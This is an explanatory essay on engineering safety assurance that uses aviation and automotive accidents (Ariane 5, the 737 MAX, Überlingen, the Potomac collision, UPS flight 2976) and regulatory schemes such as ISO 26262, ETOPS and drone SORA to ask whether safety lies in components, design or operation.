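Car manufacturers buy many parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicles the parts will go into. The car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context" for an assumed vehicle. According to the standard, as quoted in *Certify the Uncertified* (2022), the element is intended for use in several products "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration". If the assumptions don't fit a new vehicle, engineers have to analyse the consequences. The paper considers whether Jailhouse, software that divides a computer among several programs, could qualify as such an element. The paper treats evidence that the programs cannot interfere with each other as only a starting point.

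A newer standard, ISO 21448, extends the idea to parts that can be dangerous even when nothing has failed. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies it to software that plans a vehicle's path. The supplier documents its assumptions about how the carmaker will use the planner and uses them to set a limit on how often the planner's shortcomings may occur. The carmaker must then show that the assumptions hold for the complete vehicle.

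The standard lets engineers reuse a "safety element out of context" only where its assumptions hold. *A Semi-Formal Verification Methodology for Efficient Configuration Coverage* (2024), a paper on configurable chip designs, overstates this when it describes such an element as something engineers can "plug and play". In its description, they verify the element once for all its possible configurations, or justify any gaps, and then use it in any context. But verifying every configuration of a chip does not cover every vehicle that might contain it.

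McDermid and colleagues found the idea difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that carmakers could install in several ways. A car could have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, one on the rear axle alone, or one at each rear wheel. The supplier had to consider all of these uses, which McDermid and colleagues report was more complex than analysing one actual design.

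The same motor fault has different effects in different layouts. If a motor that drives a single wheel suddenly stops, the car may pull to one side. If a motor that drives the whole rear axle stops, the car is less likely to do so, but it may lose all its power if that is the only motor.

One way to deal with variety is to design for the worst case. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) proposes that carmakers selling many variants of a vehicle develop the safety measures for a single worst-case variant and apply them to the rest. The motor has no single worst layout, because a motor at a single wheel is worse for steering and a lone motor on the rear axle is worse for loss of power. A supplier that designed for both might produce a motor more expensive than any particular car needed. ISO 26262 gives limited help with such choices. *Systematic application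 of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, a paper from the carmaker Stellantis and the University of York, says that the standard lacks a systematic process for implementing safety elements out of context (SEooCs).

The supplier can still make a useful guarantee, for example that the motor will stop producing torque within a tenth of a second of an internal fault, provided that the supply voltage and temperature stay within stated limits. The supplier can establish this by testing and analysing the motor, and the guarantee holds in any car. But tests on the motor cannot show that a particular car will keep the voltage within those limits, or that the car will remain controllable when one wheel suddenly loses power. The carmaker has to check both for every layout it sells.

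A part's guarantee can therefore be reused, but only in the form "if these conditions hold, the part will behave like this". This saves taking the motor apart again for each new car, but someone still has to check the conditions each time, and they can check only those the supplier wrote down. Rushby blames unrecorded assumptions for the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

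## What accidents show about parts, design and operation

The first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996, although none of its equipment had worn out or broken. An inquiry board under the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. Its software converted a number that depended on horizontal speed to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected to save processing time. The number had never grown that large on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster.

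The equipment then followed its specification, which required a unit that met an error to report it and shut down so that the backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer interpreted the error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The board found that the designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which an identical backup is a sensible remedy.

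The calculation had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It was carried over from Ariane 4, which sometimes had to resume an interrupted countdown quickly. Switching it off at lift-off would have saved the rocket. The unit's specification left out Ariane 5's planned trajectory, and a ground test using that trajectory would have exposed the problem. A more reliable processor would not have helped. One can still call the software a faulty part, as the board in effect did, but it was faulty only on Ariane 5.

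The landing software on the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993 followed its rule too. After a wind shear warning, the crew flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual, a normal precaution, but by the time they landed the wind had become a tailwind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The thrust reversers could not open until the left wheels touched down nine seconds later, with less than half the runway left. The aircraft hit an embankment beyond the runway, and two of the 70 people on board died.

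Thomas presents this accident as the result of a flaw in the landing logic. Poland's investigators treated the crew's decisions as the main cause, and the logic and the lack of current wind information as contributing factors. Abandoning the landing would have prevented the overrun. Opening the reversers nine seconds earlier or having a more recent wind report might also have prevented it.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and, when two are about to collide, issues an instruction to one crew to climb and to the other to descend. The Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, but a Swiss controller, who had noticed the conflict late, had just told them to descend, and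 they obeyed him. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction and also descended.

The controller was working at two screens alone while his colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this arrangement at night for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his display. It had also disabled the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him. German investigators also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS if a controller contradicts it.

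Either instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had given priority to the same source. Laboratory tests can show that a TCAS unit gives the right command, but the benefit depends on what the other crew does, and therefore on a rule that applies to both crews.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an existing 737 by fitting larger engines. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor registered a high angle of attack in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal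 surface at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and this happened more than 20 times over the next several minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one, and the aircraft crashed with 157 people on board.

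In both 737 MAX crashes, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS responded to it as Boeing had specified. So a part had failed, but Boeing had decided much earlier that the aircraft could tolerate such a failure.

That decision rested on a judgement about how pilots would respond. Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure condition, two grades below catastrophic. It had tested the case in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots coped, but it had not simulated the sensor fault. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem tested in the simulator.

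Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, respond without exceptional skill or strength, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed it to assume that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft gives the assumed response time as four seconds. It also reports that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

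The assumption about pilots determined how many sensors MCAS needed. The rule on system safety assessment lets a single failure cause a major condition up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could therefore have nine unintended activations a year and still comply. That rate is tolerable only if crews handle nearly all of them. The aircraft already had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on only one.

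Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development by extending it to lower speeds. The company reassessed the hazards in the simulator in 2016 and kept their classification the same.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The House committee describes a plan to downplay the system and says that Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. Airlines wanted pilots to move from the older 737 without expensive simulator training, and a prominent new system would have made that harder to justify. An alert meant to warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, because Boeing's supplier had tied it to an optional display.

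After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false reading and told crews to disconnect the stabiliser motor with two cutout switches and leave it off. The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the nose-down trim remained and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the crew had turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

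### Three explanations of the same crashes

An engineer who puts parts first would begin with the sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and nobody detected the error, according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors that Indonesia's investigators identified. Boeing later adopted the traditional remedy, which is to compare two sensors. Defenders of the method can fairly add that its rules were sound and that Boeing had put the wrong severity into them. But the severity depended on how people would behave in a confusing cockpit, which testing the sensor could not reveal. A sensor ten times as reliable would have made the accidents rarer, but it would not have made a false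 reading any easier to survive.

In Leveson's terms, MCAS and the pilots were two controllers acting on the same stabiliser. The software was using incorrect data about the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and the pilots had no mental model of how the software worked. This explains more of what happened than the faulty sensor does, including the competing alerts, the repeated activations and the cutout switches that removed a control the crew needed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by American and foreign regulators, found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. But the existing rule required manufacturers to consider what warnings crews would get and whether they could detect faults. Boeing's engineers could have simulated a false sensor reading without adopting a new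 theory of accidents, so the crashes are evidence against both the old method and the way they applied it.

The strongest evidence for the view that people produce safety in operation comes from the Lion Air flight immediately before the accident, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same 20-degree error and landed. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, tried the cutout switches, turned them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off for the rest of the flight. The crew then trimmed with the hand wheel.

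After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and another warning light. According to the Indonesian findings, the crew did not record that the stick shaker had activated continuously or that they had used the runaway stabiliser procedure, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked the information that would have helped them most. A resilience researcher would want an airline to study that successful flight closely, and in this case what it learned could have saved 189 people. The investigators also found weaknesses in how the accident crew handled the aircraft, used checklists and communicated. Some of these weaknesses had appeared earlier in training.

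Still, the Ethiopian crew had a warning and a procedure, and these were not enough to prevent the crash. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, according to the House Transportation Committee. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, relying on crews to cope. Changing the design would have protected both flights, even if the pilots reacted more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

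### What the United States changed

The NTSB had raised the general problem 12 years before the Lion Air crash. Its *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) called the certification process sound, but found that its risk assessments did not adequately cover structural failures or failures in the interaction between people and systems. It also found no assurance that anyone would keep checking the original design assumptions against experience in service.

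In its 2019 report, the NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to require Boeing and the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond to it correctly. It also wanted validated methods for testing those assumptions, and diagnostic tools that would direct a crew to the most urgent action. Two more recommendations were to make the methods and tools mandatory once they existed, and another was to warn foreign regulators.

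The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing revised MCAS. The software now compares readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always overcome its effect with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Some of a manufacturer's employees make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA must now approve these employees, and the Act introduced penalties for supervisors who interfere with them. The Act also led to the 2024 extension of safety management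 systems to manufacturers.

Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX from one of the Act's reforms, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew alerting system after December 2022. Both versions were going to miss that deadline. In return, Congress required improvements across the 737 MAX fleet, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Keeping the cockpits alike has some safety value, since pilots may fly several versions, but the compromise left the newest versions with an alerting system that would not have met the new standard.

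### Two sound aircraft over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River beside Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) found no failure in the structure, engines or flight controls of either aircraft. Both crews and the controllers were qualified, and the investigators thought they were unlikely to have been fatigued.

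The helicopter was on Route 4, which was capped at 200 feet where it passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at that limit could be as little as 75 feet below an airliner on its normal descent path. The errors in the helicopter's altimeter system were each within tolerance, but they could add up, and the crew probably saw an altitude about 100 feet below the true one. They thought they were under the limit when they were above it. An altimeter can meet its standard and still not be accurate enough to keep two aircraft 75 feet apart.

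Controllers relied mainly on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. That night, the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he was probably looking at different lights. He had not heard the part of a radio message about the jet circling to runway 33, and someone on the helicopter blocked the controller's instruction to pass behind the jet by keying a microphone. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were available to separate the two jobs.

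The jet's TCAS worked as designed but did not prevent the collision. It gave the crew a traffic advisory but no instruction to climb or descend, because it does not issue such instructions at low altitude. The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but they did not usually watch them on low-level routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio. The helicopter's transponder was configured wrongly, so it was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B, a newer system. The NTSB concluded that this made no difference, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast.

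Much of the report concerns years of normal operation. Controllers had adopted what the investigators call a "make it work" approach to heavy traffic, and long reliance on pilots' eyesight had let practice drift in a way that made a collision more likely. Controllers had filed 520 safety reports related to the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. A local working group had proposed moving Route 4, but the FAA had refused. The investigators found no evidence that the required annual reviews of the route had taken place.

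The Army did not know that its helicopters routinely exceeded the altitude limits, because it had no programme for monitoring their flight data. One company's safety officer devoted about 80% of his safety work to occupational health. In November 2024, two months before the collision, inspectors had scored the battalion's safety management as 94% compliant.

The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route first in its statement of probable cause. Moving the route would have removed the conflict without requiring anyone to see better or react faster. The FAA deleted that stretch from its charts in March 2025. Better equipment could also have helped. In simulations of the accident, a newer collision avoidance system that gave instructions at lower altitudes cut the risk of collision by more than 90%.

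This accident is the clearest case of a loss that nobody could have predicted by inspecting the aircraft. It is harder to use in the argument between Leveson and the resilience researchers, because the route was part of the airspace's design, the drift happened in its operation, and controllers had been adapting for years to a layout they had asked the FAA to change.

### The engine that came off

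During take-off from Louisville on 4 November 2025, UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing. The aircraft rose no more than about 30 feet before crashing into an industrial area, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB may not publish its final report until early 2027, so the findings so far come from its interim documents and a hearing in May 2026.

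Two side-by-side metal lugs at the rear of the pylon held a spherical bearing that carried the load to the wing. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, reports the laboratory's finding that the bearing's outer ring, or race, had split in two. Fatigue cracks had started all around a groove on the ring's inner surface and covered about 75% of the fracture. Both lugs had also broken.

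Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, had known for years that the race could break. It believed that if one lug then failed, the other would hold. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that investigators found ten earlier failures of these bearings. Boeing heard about seven and the FAA about four, but only two were reported to both. The main events and responses were:

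| Date | Event | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | An airline reports a race broken in half and a bent lug | Boeing recommends replacing the bearing at once and the supporting bulkhead later, apparently without a formal safety review |
| August 2007 | FedEx reports a broken race to the FAA | Boeing approves a repair, but may not have known that the bearing had broken |
| September 2007 | Mechanics find a broken race and a cracked lug after 6,058 flights | Boeing's review board decides it is "not a safety issue", and Boeing redesigns the bearing |
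| May 2008 | Boeing recommends the new bearing in a service letter that does not mention the cracked lug | UPS decides that no action is needed |
| February 2011 | Boeing updates the letter after three more reports, again without mentioning lug damage | UPS reaches the same conclusion |
| 2014 | Boeing asks to delay the first detailed inspection of the lugs from 19,900 flights to 29,260 | The FAA agrees |
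| December 2022 | Another bearing fails on a FedEx aircraft | Neither Boeing nor the FAA receives a report |

Boeing overlooked a shared cause of failure, which was that a broken race could change the load on both lugs. The bent and cracked lugs from 2002 and 2007 were evidence that it did. An FAA adviser testified that information about the 2007 crack had not reached the process for reporting safety problems to the agency, and that the decision might otherwise have been very different.

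The 2011 letter also did little to remove the old bearings from service. According to the NTSB's update, Boeing recommended that airlines replace unserviceable bearings with the new design, but did not forbid them from installing the old one again. Boeing added a check for a displaced race to the maintenance manual. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed* (2026), an Associated Press report, says UPS never required the enhanced inspection. UPS replied that Boeing had called the existing inspections sufficient, had said the bearing did not threaten flight safety, and had never put the new procedure in the approved maintenance schedule. The maintenance contractor said UPS had asked its mechanics to check only for corrosion.

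The delayed inspection may have mattered more. The aircraft had made about 21,000 flights, so under the original limit of 19,900 it would already have been due for the detailed check of its lugs. Mechanics might not have found a crack then. But when UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the accident, it found broken races on three, so inspection could detect that defect.

Replacing a bearing of the old design would have prevented this accident, which is strong evidence that safety depends on reliable parts. The crew had no comparable chance to prevent it, because they had only seconds to respond after the pylon separated. UPS argues that the crash was by then inevitable, and although the company has an interest in saying so, the short time available supports its claim. Leveson's point that some systems fail harmlessly does not apply to an engine mount.

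However, the part stayed in service because of problems with organisation and information. An analysis was mistaken, letters omitted the lug damage, and reports reached one organisation but not another. The warnings also looked less distinct at the time than they do in hindsight, because Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year on problems in service, of which only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action.

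The MD-11's bearing cracked from a groove in its design, but an earlier loss of an engine and pylon began with damage done during maintenance. NTSB (1979) investigated American Airlines flight 191, a DC-10 (the MD-11's predecessor) that crashed after leaving Chicago, killing 273 people. Mechanics had damaged the pylon while using a forklift to remove and refit it together with the engine. This shortcut saved many hours of work, and the remedy was to change what mechanics did.

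### Counting causes

Individual cases cannot show how often each kind of problem occurs, and the available statistics are less helpful than they look. Careen's presentation for the airline association IATA, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports 38.7 million flights and eight fatal accidents in 2025. The rate for all accidents, fatal or not, was 1.32 per million flights, which works out to about 51 accidents. With only eight fatal accidents, reclassifying one would change a category's share by 12.5 percentage points.

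The aviation industry usually sorts accidents by what happened to the aircraft. In a loss of control in flight, the crew can no longer keep the aircraft on its intended path. In a controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground while under control. In a runway excursion, the aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway. Lion Air flight 610 counts as a loss of control and the Warsaw accident as an excursion. Neither label shows whether the remedy lay in a sensor, a line of software or a crew's decision.

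Figures that do assign causes may not show what led to the errors they count. For the US Army's 2024 fiscal year, the NTSB's Washington report cites 15 flight and two ground accidents in the most serious class, which covers deaths, permanent disabilities and damage above $2.5 million. The Army attributed nine to "human error", two to "maintenance error" and one to a bird strike. The Army publication that gave these figures also showed that pilots' flight experience had fallen by an average of 300 hours between 2013 and 2023. Some of the human errors may therefore reflect a decision about how much to let pilots fly.

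The priority a regulator gives safety-critical systems can also depend on whether it counts accidents or deaths. In its 2006 report, the NTSB defined these as systems whose failure would prevent safe flight or make the aircraft or crew less able to cope with adverse conditions. It singled out four US airline accidents between 1994 and 2001 in which such a system had failed. They made up only a sixth of the period's 24 fatal accidents, excluding the attacks of 11 September 2001, but caused about 60% of the deaths. Even these four were not purely hardware failures. In one, mechanics had not lubricated a jackscrew adequately, and in another, a pilot used the rudder excessively.

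### What investigators look for

Investigators have to decide which of the many conditions behind an accident to call causes. Hollnagel, Jonas Lundberg and Carl Rollenhagen studied eight investigation manuals and summed up the difficulty as "what you look for is what you find". An investigator whose manual describes accidents as chains of failures will search for the first failure. One who expects weaknesses in management will interview managers and usually find some, because nearly all organisations have them.

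In its Washington report, the NTSB openly adopts the theory that accidents in complex systems rarely come from isolated mistakes by pilots or controllers, and usually emerge when their actions combine with hazards that organisations have left in place. It assesses the Army against the psychologist James Reason's five attributes of a good safety culture. It finds latent hazards and a poor safety culture, as one would expect from its theory. That does not make the findings wrong, because the altitude data and the rejected proposal to move the route are facts under any theory. But an investigator with a different theory might have listed the instructor pilot's mistaken sighting first in the probable cause, much as Poland's investigators did with the crew's decisions at Warsaw.

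Investigators also disagree when they examine the same flight. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault present since the aircraft was built. American and French investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, and complained that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States was home to the manufacturer, so both had an interest in the outcome, and accident models alone can't explain the disagreement.

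Several different changes could usually have prevented a given loss, so asking which one would have done so does not settle such disputes. At Überlingen, a second controller, a working telephone or a clear rule about TCAS might each have prevented the collision. Choosing among them requires judging which is cheapest, most dependable and most likely to prevent other accidents.

Accident reports are also a biased sample, because redundancy and adaptation leave fewer records when they succeed than when they fail. If an aircraft's second hydraulic system takes over after the first one fails, or its crew notices a controller's mistake, the aircraft will usually land without a major inquiry. A collection of disasters will therefore make both redundancy and adaptation look less useful than they are.

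Physical evidence limits how much an investigator's theory can influence the result. Any competent laboratory would have found the fatigue cracks in the MD-11's bearing. The theory has more influence over whether investigators stop there or go on to ask why Boeing thought one lug would hold, why UPS did not look, and why the FAA agreed to a later inspection.

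## Approving an operation instead of a machine

After the collision over the Potomac, the FAA separated helicopters from airliners by deleting part of a route, without having to change either aircraft. Regulators can also control operations before an accident, by approving a particular use. The evidence they ask for about the aircraft, its maintenance and its crew depends on what that use involves. US airlines have flown twin-engine aircraft far from any airport under such approvals since 1985, and many drone operators now apply for similar ones.

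### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

A twin-engine airliner can keep flying if one engine fails, but its crew then has to reach an airport before the other fails too. An older US rule kept twins within 60 minutes of an adequate airport unless the FAA allowed a deviation. In 1985 the FAA began using that power to let certain twins fly longer routes (Federal Register, 2003). The programme is called ETOPS, now short for extended operations. Each approval sets a maximum diversion time, the longest the aircraft may take to reach an airport on one engine in still air.

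The approval depends partly on how the engines have performed in service. The FAA normally wants 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet for each combination of airframe and engine, but it may accept fewer if the manufacturer has relevant experience with another aircraft. It also looks at how often engines have shut down in flight, averaged over the previous 12 months.

Section 21.4 of the federal aviation regulations, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, sets limits on that rate that continue to apply after approval. The last column below, which is not in the rules, estimates how often an aircraft would lose both engines if its shutdown rate were at the limit and it were always as far from an airport as its approval allowed.

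| Approved diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Loss of both engines per billion flight hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 minutes, before airlines complete the required corrective actions | 0.05 | 10 |
| Up to 120 minutes, afterwards | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| Beyond 180 minutes elsewhere (300 minutes in this calculation) | 0.01 | 1.0 |

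The figure for 180 minutes works as follows. A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours is 1 in 50,000 per hour for each engine. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is:

2 engines × 10 hours × 1/50,000 = 4 in 10,000

The chance that the other engine shuts down during a three-hour diversion is:

3 hours × 1/50,000 = 6 in 100,000

Multiplying the two gives 2.4 in 100 million for the flight, or 2.4 per billion flight hours. If the aircraft were never more than an hour from an airport, the risk would be 0.8 per billion, a third as much with the same engines. The length of the flight cancels out, so the hourly risk is twice the square of the shutdown rate, multiplied by the diversion time. An airline can reduce it with better engines or a route that stays closer to airports. Under these rules, an engine with 0.015 shutdowns per 1,000 hours is good enough for a three-hour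 diversion but not a four-hour one.

Two of the assumptions overstate the risk. Most of a long flight is nearer to an airport than the maximum, and the FAA counts precautionary shutdowns, which crews would be unlikely to repeat on their only remaining engine. The assumption that the engines fail independently understates it. The geese that flight 1549 hit after leaving LaGuardia stopped both engines at once, and contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could do so too. If one shutdown in 10,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, that alone would add 4 losses per billion flight hours, more than the entire independent risk, and a route closer to airports would not prevent them.

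### Maintenance, dispatch and crews

Several of the maintenance rules help protect the independence that the calculation depends on. The FAA's final rule, in the Federal Register (2007), limits "dual maintenance", meaning similar work on both engines, or on another pair of critical systems, during one visit. An airline that can't avoid it must use a different mechanic for each or have a second qualified person supervise. Without this rule, a mechanic who fitted a seal wrongly on the left engine could make the same mistake on the right.

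Other checks are meant to catch a fault before the aircraft is hours from land. Mechanics carry out a special service check before departure and monitor each engine's condition and oil use. They also have to verify that earlier repairs worked. The airline writes all this into a maintenance programme for each combination of aircraft and engine, and this programme has to go beyond the airline's ordinary one, according to CustomsMobile's *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*.

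The dispatcher, who plans the flight with the captain, must name airports along the route where the aircraft could land, and check their weather and their rescue and firefighting services. The aircraft must carry enough fuel to divert from the worst point on the route, even if a loss of cabin pressure forces it down to an altitude where its engines burn more. Some equipment also has a time limit. If the cargo hold's fire suppression system lasts 195 minutes, the airline can't plan on a diversion longer than 180, because the rule requires a 15-minute margin. Crews and dispatchers need training in all of this. A flight that was acceptable on Monday may need a different route on Tuesday because fog has closed one airport, even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

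The requirements are lighter for shorter diversions. For 75-minute approvals in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile don't require a design approved for ETOPS. The FAA reviews the combination of aircraft and engine for anything that could prevent safe operation, and the combination must have enough favourable experience to show that it is reliable. The airline can also skip the special service check before the return flight.

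ETOPS thus contains a strict component requirement, but the engine shutdown rate also depends on how airlines maintain and fly the engine. The rate is calculated across the world fleet, so poor maintenance at a few airlines can raise it even when the engine's design has not changed.

### Scoring a drone flight

A drone has nobody on board, so whether a crash hurts anyone depends even more on where it flies. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, first released the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) in 2017 as a method for deciding how much evidence a given flight needs. *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) is version 2.5, and its contributors include staff from the FAA, EASA and drone companies such as Wing, Zipline and DJI.

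European rules divide drone flights into an "open" category for low risks, a "certified" category regulated much like crewed aviation, and a "specific" category between them, where SORA applies. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out the current version of SORA. The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the flight. For collisions with crewed aircraft, it is fewer than one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly look out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates aircraft.

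The operator first describes the flight and marks out the space it will use, with a margin for recovering from problems and a buffer on the ground where the drone should come down if recovery fails. The operator then works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its maximum speed and the number of people below. Each step in the table means roughly ten times as many people at risk. The operator can lower the class, for example by fitting a parachute or by showing that most people will be indoors and that the drone is unlikely to come through a roof.

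The operation next gets an air risk class, from ARC-a, where the drone should almost never meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d, where it may meet many. EASA gives parts of northern Sweden as an example of ARC-a. The operator can lower this class too, for instance by flying only at quiet times. The remaining collision risk determines how well the drone must be able to avoid other aircraft. In ARC-b, below 500 feet, a quick descent may be enough.

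The two classes together give a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. EASA presents this as a grid, in which the operation gets the higher of the level implied by its ground risk and the level implied by its air risk.

The SAIL then determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 operational safety objectives, which cover the organisation, the crew, the procedures, the maintenance and the drone's design. EASA grades each objective by "robustness". A measure is rated on how much it reduces risk and on how well the operator has shown that it does, and the lower rating is its robustness. A declaration is usually enough for the lowest grade, while the regulator or a body it appoints checks the evidence for the highest. The operator also has to show that the drone won't fly into the surrounding area, then puts everything into a portfolio, a form of safety case, for the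 regulator to assess.

### One drone over a farm and a city

A drone three metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second could inspect crops on large farms with fewer than five people per square kilometre, or carry parcels over a city centre with just under 50,000 people per square kilometre. In this example, the air risk is ARC-b in both places and the operator claims no mitigations.

| | Over farmland | Over the city |
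| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 7 |
| SAIL | II | VI |
| Objectives with no evidence required | 6 of 17 | None |
| Objectives at the highest grade | None | All 17 |
| Evidence for the design | The designer's statement may be enough | A type certificate from EASA |
| Radio link to the pilot | Unlicensed frequencies may be acceptable | Licensed frequencies only |

When the drone flies over the farm, the strictest objective is for the operating procedures, which need a medium grade. The operator has to show that the designer considered system safety and reliability only if the drone has novel or complex features. Over the city, the drone faces much the same limits on catastrophic failures as an airliner.

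The gap is so wide because the risk to people on the ground is the rate at which drones go out of control multiplied by the chance that the crash kills someone. EASA gives an example for SAIL III in which technical faults could cause one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours. It assumes that such faults cause a tenth of all losses of control, the same share that British regulators used for Concorde, so the total would be about one per 1,000 hours. If each ground class represents ten times the risk, the farm drone could go out of control about once in 100 hours and the city drone only once in a million. EASA says that the SAIL itself is not quantitative, and nobody has to measure these rates before a flight. EASA considers it sufficient for the operator to meet the objectives.

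Even for the farm flight, the containment required depends on the surrounding area, which extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes, or 6.3 kilometres at its top speed. If the average density there is below 500 people per square kilometre, and no crowd of 40,000 or more is within a kilometre, the operator needs only the lowest grade of containment. If a town raises the average to 2,000, the operator needs the middle grade, unless most people there are sheltered indoors. The city drone needs only the lowest grade in either case, because its operator has already shown that the drone is much less likely to go out of control.

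Mitigations can change the city result. If the operator shows that the drone would not break through a typical roof and that most people below are indoors, the ground class falls from 7 to 6. A parachute of the highest grade then lowers the class to 4 and the SAIL to III. The operator no longer needs a type certificate for the whole drone, but EASA must verify the parachute. Strong evidence about one component lets the operator supply weaker evidence about many others. Over the farm, the same parachute would leave the SAIL at II, because the air risk alone requires that level.

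### Europe, Britain and the United States

EASA adopted SORA 2.5 in September 2025. National regulators issue the authorisations, and some allowed a transition period. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) said Norway would accept applications under the previous version until 31 March 2026. Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some flights may continue under the old assessment into 2028.

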